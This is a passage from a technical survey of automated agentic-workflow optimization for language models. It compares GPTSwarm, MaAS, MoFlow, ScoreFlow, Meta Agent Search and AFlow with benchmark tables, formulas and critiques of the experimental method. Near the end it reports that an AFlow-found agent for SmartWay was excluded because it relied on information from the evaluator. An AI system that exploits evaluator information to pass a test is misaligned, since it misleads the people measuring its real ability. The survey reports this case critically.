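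So about 6.5 points seem to come from the placement of the edges rather than their number. The standard errors are 2.8 points for the optimized graphs and 5.5 for the random ones, so the difference is about one standard error, too small to rule out chance. The experiment also used the same 20 puzzles for optimization and evaluation. The score counted the best of the solutions each graph returned, judged against the answer key, which a user with an unsolved puzzle does not have.

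GPT-4-Turbo scored 80.0 percent on the crosswords when it ran in one of the optimized swarms, compared with 66.8 percent using tree of thoughts alone. Zhuge and colleagues then optimized the GPT-3.5 swarm's prompts by adding worked examples, which raised its score from 57.5 to 66.8 percent, nearly as large a gain as the whole gain from edge optimization.

The other two benchmarks did not involve edge optimization. On HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions, a single agent tested and repaired its code using the tests in the problem statement. Node optimization gave each node up to four worked examples, and accuracy rose from 76 to 88 percent.

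Zhuge and colleagues used no optimization on GAIA, whose questions require web searches, file reading and other tools. Seven copies of a tree-of-thoughts agent voted on the answer and scored 18.5 percent on average, while GPT-4-Turbo alone scored 9.7 percent. On the easiest level, a direct call to the model scored 16.6 percent, one copy of the agent with its tools scored 25.7 percent, and seven copies scored 30.6 percent. The seven copies took almost six times as long as one. The GAIA result is therefore evidence for tools and repeated attempts, but not for search.

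Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Test-time Compute-optimal Scaling as an Optimizable Graph*, later adapted GPTSwarm's edge search to a harder problem, in which the search also chooses each node's role and its model, from a pool of small open models. Over three benchmarks, the GPTSwarm method averaged 46 percent and random search 49 percent, although the GPTSwarm method finished in less than half the time. Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute its lower score to local optima. REINFORCE can get stuck in these because an edge whose probability has dropped close to zero is rarely sampled, so the search gets little evidence that could raise that probability again.

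Their own method, Agent-REINFORCE, has a language model read the results and revise the probabilities, and it averaged 61 percent. Some of that advantage came from choosing better models at the start. When they gave GPTSwarm the same help choosing models, plus a penalty on edges, its MMLU score rose from 42 to 53 percent, close to Agent-REINFORCE's 54. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPTSwarm rose only from 40 to 45 percent, compared with 56 for Agent-REINFORCE.

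### MaAS: a workflow for each question

GPTSwarm learns one set of probabilities and applies it to every question in the benchmark, while MaAS makes the probabilities depend on the question. MaAS also uses larger building blocks called operators, each a small workflow with its own prompts and tools. The starting set includes most of the hand-made patterns: chain of thought, self-consistency with five samples, self-refine with up to five rounds, debate among three copies, a ranking of answers from three models, a test writer for code, and ReAct.

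The agentic supernet arranges these operators in layers, four in the main experiments. (In neural architecture search, a supernet is one large network that contains all the candidate networks as parts.) Every layer $\ell$ gives each operator $O$ a probability $\pi_\ell(O)$, which depends on the choices in earlier layers. A set of choices for all the layers is a workflow $\mathcal{G}$, and its probability is the product

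$$p(\mathcal{G}) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \prod_{O \in \mathcal{V}_\ell} \pi_\ell(O),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $\mathcal{V}_\ell$ is the set of operators chosen in layer $\ell$.

A small neural network, the controller, makes the choices. It works as follows:

1. A text-embedding model turns the question, and a description of each operator, into lists of numbers that capture their meaning.
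2. For the first layer, the controller gives every operator a score based on the question.
3. It takes operators from the top of the ranking until their scores add up to more than 0.3. An operator with a score of 0.45 would run alone. If the two best had 0.2 and 0.15, both would run.
4. For the next layer it does the same, now also taking into account the operators it has already chosen.
5. It stops after the last layer, or earlier if it picks a special early-exit operator.

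Early exit lets the system use only one or two operators for a simple question. In two easy examples from Zhang, Niu and colleagues, the controller gave early exit probabilities of 0.37 and 0.47 at the second layer. Harder questions went through more layers.

### Putting cost in the objective

MaAS uses the kind of objective that Yue and colleagues describe. It trains the supernet to maximize the average of $U - \lambda C$ over the benchmark's questions, where $U$ is the quality of the sampled workflow's answer, $C$ is the cost in tokens and $\lambda$ is again the weight on cost. For each training question, MaAS samples $K$ workflows (four in the experiments), runs them, and gives each one a weight:

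$$m_k = \frac{s_k}{s_1 + \dots + s_K} - \lambda\, \frac{c_k}{c_1 + \dots + c_K}.$$

Here $s_k$ is the probability that the $k$-th workflow produces the correct answer, and $c_k$ is its cost. The first term is the workflow's share of the success among the four samples, and the second is $\lambda$ times its share of the cost. Training then makes workflows with higher weights more likely for questions of that kind.

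Suppose the first two workflows answer correctly and the other two do not, and that they cost 1, 5, 2 and 2 units. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the weights are 0.499, 0.495, −0.002 and −0.002. Correctness affects the weights far more than cost does, and cost mostly separates workflows that do equally well. In the experiments $\lambda$ was at most 0.01, so cost never lowered a weight by more than 0.01, though small differences still add up over many updates.

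MaAS also revises the operators. A language model reviews a run and suggests changes to an operator's prompt, temperature or internal structure, much as TextGrad does for prompts.

These are the test scores in percent with GPT-4o-mini as the executor. AFlow, which searches over workflows written as code, also used GPT-4o-mini to write its workflows here, although it was designed to write them with a stronger model.

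| Benchmark | Single call | GPTSwarm | AFlow | MaAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 87.5 | 89.1 | 91.2 | 92.3 |
| MATH (hard competition problems) | 46.3 | 47.9 | 51.3 | 51.8 |
| MultiArith (arithmetic word problems) | 96.9 | 96.8 | 96.2 | 98.8 |
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 87.1 | 89.3 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| MBPP (basic Python problems) | 71.8 | 77.4 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| GAIA (questions that require tools) | 4.7 | 16.3 | 8.0 | 20.7 |

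On the first five benchmarks, MaAS beat AFlow by an average of 1.3 points. On MATH, the difference was fewer than three of the 486 test questions. On GAIA, however, MaAS scored more than twice as high as AFlow. GAIA's questions require quite different tools, and a workflow that suits file reading may be of no use for a web search, so choosing a workflow for each question should help most there.

MaAS's savings in money and time are clearer than its gains in accuracy. On MATH, training cost $3.38 for MaAS, $7.02 for GPTSwarm and $22.50 for AFlow. Answering the 486 test questions then cost $0.42, $0.93 and $1.66, respectively. Training took 53 minutes for MaAS and 184 minutes for AFlow.

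Zhang, Niu and colleagues also removed parts of MaAS one at a time, including two meant to save money, early exit and the cost term. Without early exit, the cost per question rose by 65 percent on HumanEval and 21 percent on MATH, and accuracy fell by 1.4 and 0.3 points. Without the cost term, the cost rose by 37 and 49 percent, while accuracy changed by less than a point in either direction.

Revising the operators contributed most to MaAS's accuracy. Without this step, the score fell by 2.7 points on HumanEval and 3.6 on MATH, leaving MaAS only 1.9 points better than a single call on MATH. Most of the gain on MATH therefore came from rewriting the operators rather than choosing among them, which fits later evidence that prompts matter more than connections.

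A trained supernet also works with other models and on other benchmarks. After training with GPT-4o-mini, it raised the MATH score of Llama-3.1-70B from 31.9 to 43.0 percent and that of Qwen-2.5-72B from 63.8 to 69.4 percent. A supernet trained only on HumanEval's programming problems scored 50.3 percent on MATH, close to the 51.8 percent scored by one trained on MATH. AFlow scored 47.2 percent in the same test. These results suggest that much of what the supernet learns is not specific to one kind of question. The controller could also use an operator that was absent during training, because it scores operators by their descriptions. When the experimenters added debate only at test time, the controller selected it for a reasonable share of questions.

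With this objective, the user has to choose $\lambda$ before training and retrain to change it. *MoFlow* (Lu, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by searching for a set of workflows with different balances of accuracy, cost, speed, robustness to rewording and consistency between runs. Like GEPA, it discards a workflow only if another one dominates it. On SWE-Bench, a test of repairing real software, a single search produced workflows ranging from one repair step that used 25,000 tokens to four steps that used 194,000.

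Lu and colleagues compared MoFlow with six earlier methods, which they adapted to the five goals and reran for each of eleven sets of priorities. MoFlow covered the range of trade-offs best, with an average score of 24.0, followed by Meta Agent Search (21.7), AFlow (20.4) and MaAS (17.9). Each method had to produce one workflow per set of priorities, so MaAS could not benefit from adapting its workflow to each question. MoFlow's search used about 132 million tokens on a set of competition problems, whereas the earlier methods averaged between 6 and 29 million for each set of priorities.

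### One workflow per benchmark or one per question

Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy questions that a single call always gets right and 50 hard ones that require a debate of six calls. A method that picks one workflow for the whole benchmark must use debate on every question to get them all right, which takes 600 calls. A method that chooses a workflow for each question could do it with 350, but it has to recognize the hard questions before trying to answer them, and it may get a hard question wrong if it mistakes it for an easy one. A single workflow is also easier to check because the validation score is measured on the same program that will run, whereas a method like MaAS may assemble a combination of operators that it has never tested.

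*Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches directly, using AFlow for the whole-benchmark approach and ScoreFlow for the per-question approach. ScoreFlow, introduced in *Score-Flow* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), uses a small language model to write a new workflow for every question. The table gives test results in percent. "Any of five" is the share of questions that at least one of AFlow's five best workflows answered correctly, and "five repeats" is the share that at least one of five runs of its single best workflow answered correctly.

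| Benchmark | AFlow's best workflow | Any of five | Five repeats | ScoreFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 90.3 | 93.9 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
| HumanEval | 99.2 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| GSM8K | 96.6 | 97.4 | 96.9 | 97.8 |
| MATH | 82.9 | 87.0 | 83.4 | 84.4 |

Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that a handful of fixed workflows, or even repeated runs of one, can provide most of the benefit of writing a workflow for each question. The two middle columns favor AFlow because a question counts as solved in them if any of five attempts is right, and a user would still need a way to tell which attempt that was. ScoreFlow's figure is its average accuracy with one workflow per question. Comparing the first and last columns is fairer. ScoreFlow, which does the extra work of writing a workflow for every question, was ahead by a small margin of 1.2 to 1.4 points on three benchmarks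 and behind by 0.3 on HumanEval.

MoFlow can search for one workflow per benchmark or one per question, and Lu and colleagues tried both on six benchmarks. The per-question workflows used 1.1 to 1.6 times as many tokens per problem and were no better on any of the other goals. Much of what looked good during the per-question searches did not hold up on new questions, probably because a search on a single question can easily fit its workflow to that question's peculiarities.

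A compromise is to prepare several workflows in advance and choose among them when a question arrives. *FlowBank* (2026) builds on the observation that a search like AFlow's tries many workflows but keeps only one, although the rejected ones often solve questions that the chosen one misses. It assembles a pool of workflows that cover different questions and sends each new question to one of them. Choosing the pool by individual scores alone is not enough, because the highest-scoring workflows may all solve the same questions.

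### Models trained to write workflows

ScoreFlow is one of the newer methods that train a language model to write workflows while the executor stays frozen. The writer is Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and the executor is GPT-4o-mini. For each training question, the writer produces eight workflows as Python code. The executor runs them, and each gets a score between 0 and 1. ScoreFlow then pairs better and worse workflows for the same question and trains the writer to prefer the better one in each pair, a technique called direct preference optimization. The cycle runs three times.

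Scores from a few runs are noisy, so Wang, Yang and colleagues sample each pair with probability proportional to the cube of the difference between its scores. A pair with scores of 1 and 0 is therefore drawn 27 times as often as a pair with scores of 2/3 and 1/3. The scores also enter the training objective, so a clear success or failure changes the weights more than a doubtful one.

In ScoreFlow's own tests on six benchmarks, it averaged 85.3 percent, compared with 80.6 for AFlow and 76.0 for a single call. Its lead over AFlow was largest on MATH, where it scored 64.4 percent against 55.8. On the same benchmark, plain fine-tuning on the better workflows gave 54.8 percent, slightly below AFlow's score, and standard preference optimization gave 60.4. Writing a workflow for each question thus gave no advantage until the model that wrote the workflows was trained on failures as well as successes.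 Wang, Xu and colleagues found much smaller gaps because all the scores in their test were higher, which left less room for improvement.

*FlowReasoner* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a writer to reason before it designs a workflow. The writer first learns to imitate DeepSeek R1's reasoning, then undergoes reinforcement learning with a reward that covers performance, complexity and efficiency. On three programming benchmarks it beat o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, by 10.5 percent. Several systems from 2026 train the writer to build a workflow step by step, so that each step can be rewarded or penalized separately. Lu and colleagues describe two of them: FlowSteer, which makes small edits to a workflow on a canvas, and SkillFlow, which uses a growing collection of skills. In their comparison on competition problems, which again allowed only one workflow per set of priorities,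 SkillFlow did better than every other method with Claude Haiku 4.5 but worse than all of them with Gemini 3 Flash.

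## Searching over workflows written as code: Meta Agent Search and AFlow

ScoreFlow represents workflows as Python code, as did two influential methods from 2024. In Hu, Lu and Clune's Meta Agent Search, a language model writes one new program after another. AFlow improves existing programs by one small change at a time. Both methods can produce loops, conditions and new kinds of steps. GPTSwarm and MaAS can use these only if they fit inside a node or an operator.

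### What code can express

Hu and colleagues argue that a search over code could in theory discover any possible agentic system. Python is Turing complete, meaning that with enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that another language can. A workflow is a computation that calls models and tools, so some Python program can implement it. A GPTSwarm graph can be seen as a program without loops, and a prompt as text inside the program.

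For the twenty arithmetic questions in the earlier example, a candidate could look like this (simplified):

```python
def forward(self, question):
    expression = self.model("Write this as one Python expression.", question)
    result = self.run_python(expression)
    if result is None:
        return self.model("Solve this step by step.", question)
    return result
```

The second model call happens only when Python cannot evaluate the expression. If the two calls were nodes in a GPTSwarm graph, both would run on every question.

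The theoretical claim is about what the search space contains, but a search that tries thirty programs covers almost none of that space, and which thirty it tries depends on what the meta agent tends to write. Hu and colleagues consider this dependence an advantage of using code, because language models have learned from a great deal of code, while a custom graph language would be unfamiliar to them. People can also read and debug the resulting programs.

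The meta agent works inside a framework of fewer than 100 lines that handles model calls and prompt formatting, and it writes only the function `forward`. If a workflow needs a tool that the framework lacks, the meta agent has to program it from scratch.

### How Meta Agent Search works

The search repeats a simple loop:

1. The archive starts with hand-designed agents and their scores. There were five on the ARC puzzles, including chain of thought, self-consistency, self-refine and debate, and seven on the other benchmarks.
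2. The meta agent receives the framework code, the whole archive and a list of common coding mistakes. It writes down its reasoning, a name for the new agent and the code.
3. The meta agent compares its proposal with the archive. If the proposal isn't innovative enough, it writes a different one.
4. It checks the code again for the common mistakes.
5. The program runs the new agent on the validation questions. If the code crashes, the meta agent receives the error message and tries to repair it, up to five times.
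6. The agent and its score enter the archive, and the loop returns to step 2.

The main prompt directs the meta agent to maximize the metric with "interestingly new agents" and, in capital letters, to think outside the box. It also suggests drawing on academic papers. The emphasis on novelty comes from the view in open-ended search research that an odd idea with a poor score can lead to a good one later.

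Meta Agent Search never discards a weak agent and has no rule for choosing which agent to build on. Scores affect the search only by appearing in the meta agent's prompt, and the meta agent may not act on them. The prompt doesn't show which questions an agent got wrong, a limitation that Hu and colleagues acknowledge. By the last of 30 iterations, the prompt includes the code of up to 36 earlier agents.

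The scores are also imprecise. In reading, math and general knowledge, each agent answered 128 validation questions once. For an agent that is right half the time, the standard error is more than 4 percentage points, so the archive can easily list two agents in the wrong order.

A full run, including the final tests, cost about $300 on these benchmarks and about $500 on ARC. Most of the money went to GPT-3.5 calls made by the candidates.

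### The ARC experiment

In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Hu and colleagues used puzzles from the easy public set with grids of at most 5 × 5 cells. The agents had to write the rule as a Python function, which they could test on the example pairs. GPT-4 wrote 25 agents, which ran on GPT-3.5.

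The best discovered agent solved 13.7 percent of the test puzzles. The best hand-designed agent, self-consistency, solved 8.0 percent, and chain of thought solved 6.0 percent. Each agent attempted each of the 60 puzzles five times, so the first two scores correspond to 41 and 24 correct answers out of 300. Their 95 percent confidence intervals, ±3.9 and ±3.2 points, overlap slightly. The uncertainty about new puzzles is larger, because five attempts at one puzzle are far from independent. Luck probably also contributed to the 13.7 percent, because Hu and colleagues ran every discovered agent on the test puzzles and this was the highest score.

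They trace the winning design through the archive. In iteration 3, the meta agent wrote an agent that generates several answers, refines them and combines the best. Iterations 5, 11 and 12 introduced varied feedback, feedback from simulated experts and simulated human feedback. None of these ideas scored especially well at first, but the best agent combines all of them:

1. Five calls each write a program. The agent keeps the programs that solve at least one example pair.
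2. For each remaining program, one call gives "human-like" feedback, and three more comment as experts on efficiency, readability and simplicity.
3. Another call revises the program three times using this feedback, and the agent tests each revision on the examples.
4. The agent ranks the programs by the number of examples they solve, and a last call writes the final program from the top three.

The design takes up to 41 calls per puzzle, while the self-consistency baseline samples five answers. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of the design from the benefit of more attempts.

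The published code also casts doubt on the importance of the feedback. Before each revision, the agent merges all the comments and is supposed to remove repetition. But the code splits the text into single words, drops the duplicates and joins the rest in arbitrary order, so the model call that makes the revision receives a scrambled list of words. If this agent was still the best of 25, much of its success probably came from writing several programs and keeping those that worked on the examples.

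### Reading, math, general knowledge and science

Hu and colleagues ran a separate search of 30 iterations on each of four other benchmarks, using the same two models. The reading benchmark, DROP, uses an F1 score, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | Prompt optimization | Meta Agent Search | Same, from an empty archive |
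|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| MGSM (math in several languages) | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 | 32.7 |

The gains in reading (13.6 points) and math (14.4 points) are far outside the confidence intervals. In general knowledge and science the intervals overlap, so there may be no gain. Hu and colleagues suggest that a better workflow can prevent mistakes in calculation or reading but can't supply facts that GPT-3.5 lacks. Yang and Li later made a similar argument about prompts.

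Prompt optimization here means OPRO, which derives new prompts from earlier ones and their scores. It improved somewhat in reading but did worse than debate in math. This supports searching over more than prompts, although OPRO is older and simpler than optimizers such as MIPRO and GEPA.

The math result is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. A search that started from an empty archive found an agent that scored 67.5 percent, 14 points more than the agent from the seeded search. Hu and colleagues think the meta agent explored a wider range of strategies because it had no examples to imitate, but two searches with the same settings might also differ this much by chance. The confidence intervals account for the sampling of test answers but not for variation between repeated searches. This 14-point difference is about as large as the gain over debate that the paper reports for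 math.

The hand-designed agents also scored surprisingly low. On GSM8K, Hu and colleagues got 34.9 percent from GPT-3.5 with chain of thought. Khattab and colleagues had reported 72.9 percent using DSPy, which added bootstrapped examples. The model versions and prompts differed, and worked examples help, but 38 points is a large difference. The best discovered agent scored 69.5 percent, still below the DSPy result, which needed only one model call. Part of the gain in math may therefore recover accuracy that the framework's own baselines had lost.

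### Do the discovered agents transfer?

A workflow is more useful if it also works on other tasks and models. Hu and colleagues ran three agents from the seeded math search on other benchmarks without further changes.

| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | Three agents found on MGSM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.6 | 69.5, 64.5, 64.9 |
| GSM-Hard (the same kind of problem with larger numbers) | 18.0 | 31.2, 30.1, 27.6 |
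| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 78.5 | 81.5, 82.6, 80.6 |
| ASDiv (simple word problems) | 89.2 | 91.8, 89.9, 89.8 |
| DROP | 65.8 | 70.4, 70.4, 71.9 |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 62.4, 67.0, 64.8 |
| GPQA | 31.6 | 28.6, 28.7, 29.9 |

The agents transferred well to other math problems and to reading. On MMLU, two of the three scored lower than self-consistency, and on GPQA all three scored lower than self-refine, though these differences are within the margin of error. Much as in the original results, gains were large where GPT-3.5 made avoidable mistakes and small or absent where it lacked the knowledge.

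In a second test, Hu and colleagues moved three ARC agents from GPT-3.5 to other models. They had chosen these three for their test accuracy, so the GPT-3.5 scores of the three are somewhat inflated. The new runs also used the same 60 puzzles, and an agent that happened to suit those puzzles could keep its advantage with a different model. (For the math agents, the paper calls them the "top 3" without giving the rule.)

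With GPT-4, all three agents beat every baseline, scoring 30.0, 32.3 and 37.0 percent against 23.0 for self-refine. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one reached 48.3 percent, but the other two scored 38.7 and 39.7, about the same as self-refine at 39.3. With Claude 3 Haiku, the agent that had been best with GPT-3.5 scored slightly below self-refine.

The agent that did best with all three new models had a simpler feedback step and relied more on repeated refinement. Hu and colleagues infer that GPT-3.5 is poor at judging answers and needs elaborate feedback, which better models don't need. If so, a workflow tuned to a weak model's faults can hinder a stronger one.

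### AFlow: a tree of workflows

Zhang and colleagues also represent workflows as code, but they criticize Meta Agent Search for keeping its history in one long list. They argue that the meta agent loses track of what worked as the list grows. AFlow instead organizes the history as a tree, using a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. Each node is a complete workflow instead of a board position, and each branch is one change to the workflow.

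AFlow also searches a smaller space. The model, the temperature and the output format stay fixed, and the search changes only the prompts and the code that connects the calls. Its building blocks are seven operators:

- Generate writes an answer or a program, and Format puts an answer into the required form.
- Review and Revise criticizes an answer and then corrects it.
- Ensemble shows the model several answers labeled with letters and has it choose one.
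- Test runs a program on test cases and lets the model repair it, for up to three rounds.
- Programmer writes Python code to solve a problem and runs it, with up to three attempts.
- Custom makes a call with any prompt that the meta agent writes.

MaAS later used a similar idea, but it can only choose operators and arrange them in layers. AFlow's meta agent connects operators with ordinary code, so a workflow can, for example, attempt a repair only if a test fails.

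Before the search, AFlow sets aside 20 percent of the questions for validation. It runs a blank template, a single call with no special prompt, on them five times and keeps only the questions whose scores varied most. Testing on questions that every workflow answers correctly would waste money, since they can't show which workflow is better. However, this filter also removes questions that the template always gets wrong, and a better workflow might solve those. If a model always got the same 13 of 20 arithmetic questions right and the other seven wrong, none of the scores would vary, even though a workflow that calculates with Python could solve all seven.

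Each round then has four steps:

1. **Selection.** AFlow picks a workflow from those with the highest scores, plus the blank template.
2. **Expansion.** The meta agent receives this workflow, a list of earlier changes to it with their effects, and logs that compare its answers with the correct ones. It makes a single change, such as adding an operator or rewriting a prompt.
3. **Evaluation.** AFlow runs the new workflow five times on the validation questions and takes the average score.
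4. **Backpropagation.** AFlow stores the change with the parent workflow, along with whether it raised the score. If the search returns to that parent, the meta agent can repeat successes and avoid failures.

In tree search, backpropagation usually means passing each result all the way up to the root. A game-playing program does this so that it rates a position higher when the positions below it turn out well. AFlow passes a record of the change to the parent, but it selects workflows only by their own scores, so a mediocre workflow is no more likely to be selected for having led to several good ones. The tree mainly serves to organize the record of what has been tried.

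Because AFlow makes one change at a time instead of writing a new program each round, it is easier to tell which changes help. If a workflow differs from its parent only by an extra review step, the difference in their scores is evidence about that step. In Meta Agent Search, a new agent may differ from earlier ones in many ways at once. However, AFlow can miss two changes that help only in combination, like the two prompts in the encyclopedia pipeline, unless it happens to build on the first change even though that change has not yet helped.

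The search ends after 20 rounds, or earlier if the best workflows have stopped improving.

### Choosing which workflow to change

AFlow chooses workflow $i$ from a pool of $n$ with the probability

$$P(i) = \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n} + (1-\lambda) \cdot \frac{e^{\alpha (s_i - s_{\max})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\alpha (s_j - s_{\max})}},$$

where $s_i$ is the workflow's score and $s_{\max}$ is the highest score in the pool. The first term gives every workflow the same chance. The second favors high scores, and $\alpha$ determines how strongly. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Zhang and colleagues give $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.4$ in the main text.

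Suppose the pool contains three workflows scoring 90, 92 and 95 percent. The weights $e^{\alpha(s_i - s_{\max})}$ are $e^{-2} = 0.135$, $e^{-1.2} = 0.301$ and $e^0 = 1$, which add up to 1.436. The best workflow's probability is therefore $0.2/3 + 0.8 \times 1/1.436 = 0.62$.

The result depends heavily on the scale of the scores. If the program stores them as 0.90, 0.92 and 0.95, the exponents are close to zero and all three workflows have nearly the same chance of being selected. The scores would then have almost no effect once a workflow had entered the pool. The formula makes sense only with percentages, so Zhang and colleagues presumably intended those.

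The settings are also inconsistent. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix swaps the two values, and the defaults in AFlow's public code are $\lambda = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, with a pool of four. The defaults in the code spread the choices more evenly:

| Score | Main text, as percentages | Main text, as fractions | Released code's settings, as percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.14 | 0.331 | 0.23 |
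| 92 | 0.23 | 0.333 | 0.30 |
| 95 | 0.62 | 0.336 | 0.47 |

With the main text's settings, each extra point multiplies a workflow's weight by about 1.5. A workflow that gains three points by luck can then be chosen in most later rounds, which is one reason to average five runs before recording a score. The first term limits this effect. If the blank template joins the pool with a score of 80, it still has a 5 percent chance in every round, so the search can always restart from it.

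### What AFlow achieved

Zhang and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the meta agent and GPT-4o-mini as the executor. They tested the winning workflow three times on the remaining 80 percent of the questions and averaged the scores. Their table lists Meta Agent Search as ADAS, after the title of Hu and colleagues' paper. The scores for HotpotQA and DROP are F1 scores.

| Benchmark | Single call | Self-consistency | Meta Agent Search | AFlow |
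|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-article questions) | 68.1 | 68.9 | 64.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP (reading) | 68.3 | 78.8 | 76.6 | 80.6 |
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 87.0 | 91.6 | 82.4 | 94.7 |
| MBPP (basic Python problems) | 71.8 | 73.6 | 53.4 | 83.4 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 92.7 | 92.7 | 90.8 | 93.5 |
| MATH (hard competition problems) | 48.6 | 50.4 | 35.4 | 56.2 |
| Average | 72.8 | 76.0 | 67.2 | 80.3 |

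AFlow scored highest on all six benchmarks. The paper reports a relative advantage of 5.7 percent over hand-designed methods. AFlow scored 80.3 and the hand-designed methods 76.0, a difference of 4.3 points.

More than a third of that advantage comes from MBPP, where AFlow had a test case for each problem that the hand-designed baselines lacked. Its best MBPP workflow writes three programs, picks one, tests it, and makes one more call to repair it if the test fails. MBPP has no public test cases, so Zhang and colleagues gave the Test operator the first test case of each problem. The MBPP comparison therefore shows that running a program on a test case before submitting it helps. A hand-written test-and-repair workflow with the same test case would be the natural baseline for judging the search itself.

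Zhang and colleagues followed a search on GSM8K round by round. The search began with the blank template, added operators in rounds 2 and 3, and improved a prompt in rounds 8 and 10. In round 5, the meta agent added a review step that changed answers without reasoning about them, and accuracy fell. In round 14, it had the model rephrase each problem first, but the new prompt overemphasized discounts, and accuracy fell again. AFlow recorded both changes as failures and returned to better workflows.

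They also repeated this search with every operator removed except Custom. AFlow still reached 93.1 percent, compared with 93.5 with all the operators, and it built its own version of an ensemble. Zhang and colleagues think this suggests that the search can work without human-designed parts. The evidence is weak, because a single call already scored 92.7 percent, leaving little room for the operators to make a difference. The meta agent also didn't have to invent the ensemble, since its prompt recommends ensembles and explains how to build one. An ablation on MATH or MBPP, where AFlow gained much more, would have been more informative.

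AFlow's workflows transferred fairly well to other models. Zhang and colleagues took the HumanEval workflow found with GPT-4o-mini and ran it on three other models, where it beat all the hand-designed methods. Its lead was 1.5 points, or two of the 131 test questions, with both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A workflow found with DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 94.7 percent on that model but only 90.8 percent on GPT-4o-mini, slightly less than self-consistency.

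GPT-4o-mini reached 94.7 percent on HumanEval with its own workflow, compared with 93.9 percent for a single call to the much more expensive GPT-4o, a difference of one correct answer in 131. The lower cost is a more practical advantage. According to Zhang and colleagues, such workflows can let a small model beat GPT-4o on some tasks at 4.55 percent of the cost.

The choice of meta agent also seems to matter. In the MaAS comparison, where GPT-4o-mini also wrote the workflows, AFlow scored about 4 points lower on HumanEval and 5 points lower on MATH than it did here.

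### Why the two papers disagree

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, Meta Agent Search outperformed every hand-designed agent on every benchmark. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it averaged 67.2, below a single plain call. DROP is the only benchmark on which both groups ran the search, and it explains much of the conflict:

| Method on DROP | Hu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini |
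|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 64.2 | 78.5 |
| Self-consistency | 64.4 | 78.8 |
| Self-refine | 59.2 | 70.2 |
| Meta Agent Search | 79.4 | 76.6 |

The scores for Meta Agent Search are similar in both columns, but the baselines are 11 to 14 points higher with GPT-4o-mini. GPT-3.5 made many mistakes that a complicated workflow could correct. GPT-4o-mini with chain of thought made fewer, so extra steps have more chances to spoil a correct answer than to fix a wrong one. Both papers can be right about DROP, because a workflow search can produce a large gain with one model and a small loss with its successor.

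This doesn't explain MATH and MBPP, where Meta Agent Search scored 13 and 18 points below a single call. If chain of thought is in the initial archive and the search returns the agent with the best validation score, the result should seldom be much worse than chain of thought. Zhang and colleagues blame the long list of past agents, and *SPOGW* (2025) repeats the criticism that irrelevant information accumulates and the agents become too complex. That could explain why the search finds no improvement, but it could still return an agent from the initial archive.

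Another possible cause is a technical fault in how the method ran. For example, Hu and colleagues' framework requires every reply in JSON, a strict data format that needs special codes for the quotation marks and line breaks in a program and the backslashes in a mathematical formula. Mistakes in these codes would lower scores mainly on programming and advanced math, where Meta Agent Search did worst, and would hardly affect GSM8K. This is only a guess, but a baseline can fail for reasons unrelated to its search algorithm.

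The MaAS paper also found that Meta Agent Search scored clearly below AFlow and, on average, below a single call to GPT-4o-mini. An error by Zhang and colleagues alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, although a weakness in Hu and colleagues' framework could have affected both groups. Either way, the original gains of 14 points with GPT-3.5 are poor evidence of what Meta Agent Search would add to a newer model.

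### Code search in 2026

AFlow remains in use with newer models. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) uses it with GPT-5.4 as the meta agent to produce a large collection of workflows for study. It keeps the 20 rounds and the selection settings from AFlow's main text, and runs each search five times to reduce the effect of chance. Each search may use up to 8,000 model calls.

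MoFlow builds a workflow step by step. To reduce scoring, it uses a small trained network to predict how accurate, robust and consistent the finished workflow will be. These qualities can be measured only on a finished workflow, so the predictions help determine which partial ones to complete. Lu and colleagues trained and checked the network on 801 workflows they had already scored. A search still used between 116 and 597 million tokens to run its candidates.

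Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures*, used a coding agent as the meta agent. It can open files, run commands and read logs before it makes a change, whereas the meta agent in the original methods writes a small program in one reply. They needed this because their candidates are embodied agents, which see and act through a simulated or real robot and consist of many files. They adapted Meta Agent Search and AFlow to this setting and added a new method, KDLoop, which records a hypothesis before each experiment and the lesson afterwards. Claude Opus 4.7 directed the searches, and most of the agents ran on GPT-5 mini.

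Each search started from a published agent. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, on test episodes that the search had never used:

| Starting agent | Meta Agent Search | AFlow | KDLoop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapGPT (navigation) | +5.1 | +6.6 | +5.6 |
| ExploreEQA (questions about a building's interior) | no improvement found | +4.0 | +3.3 |
| SmartWay (navigation) | −9.0 | excluded | +0.3 |

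Zhou and colleagues excluded AFlow's SmartWay agent because it relied on information from the evaluator. On ExploreEQA, the confidence intervals include zero. The gains on MapGPT are statistically significant, but none of the three methods is clearly better than the others. Zhou and colleagues didn't give the methods equal amounts of computation, so the table can't be used to rank them.

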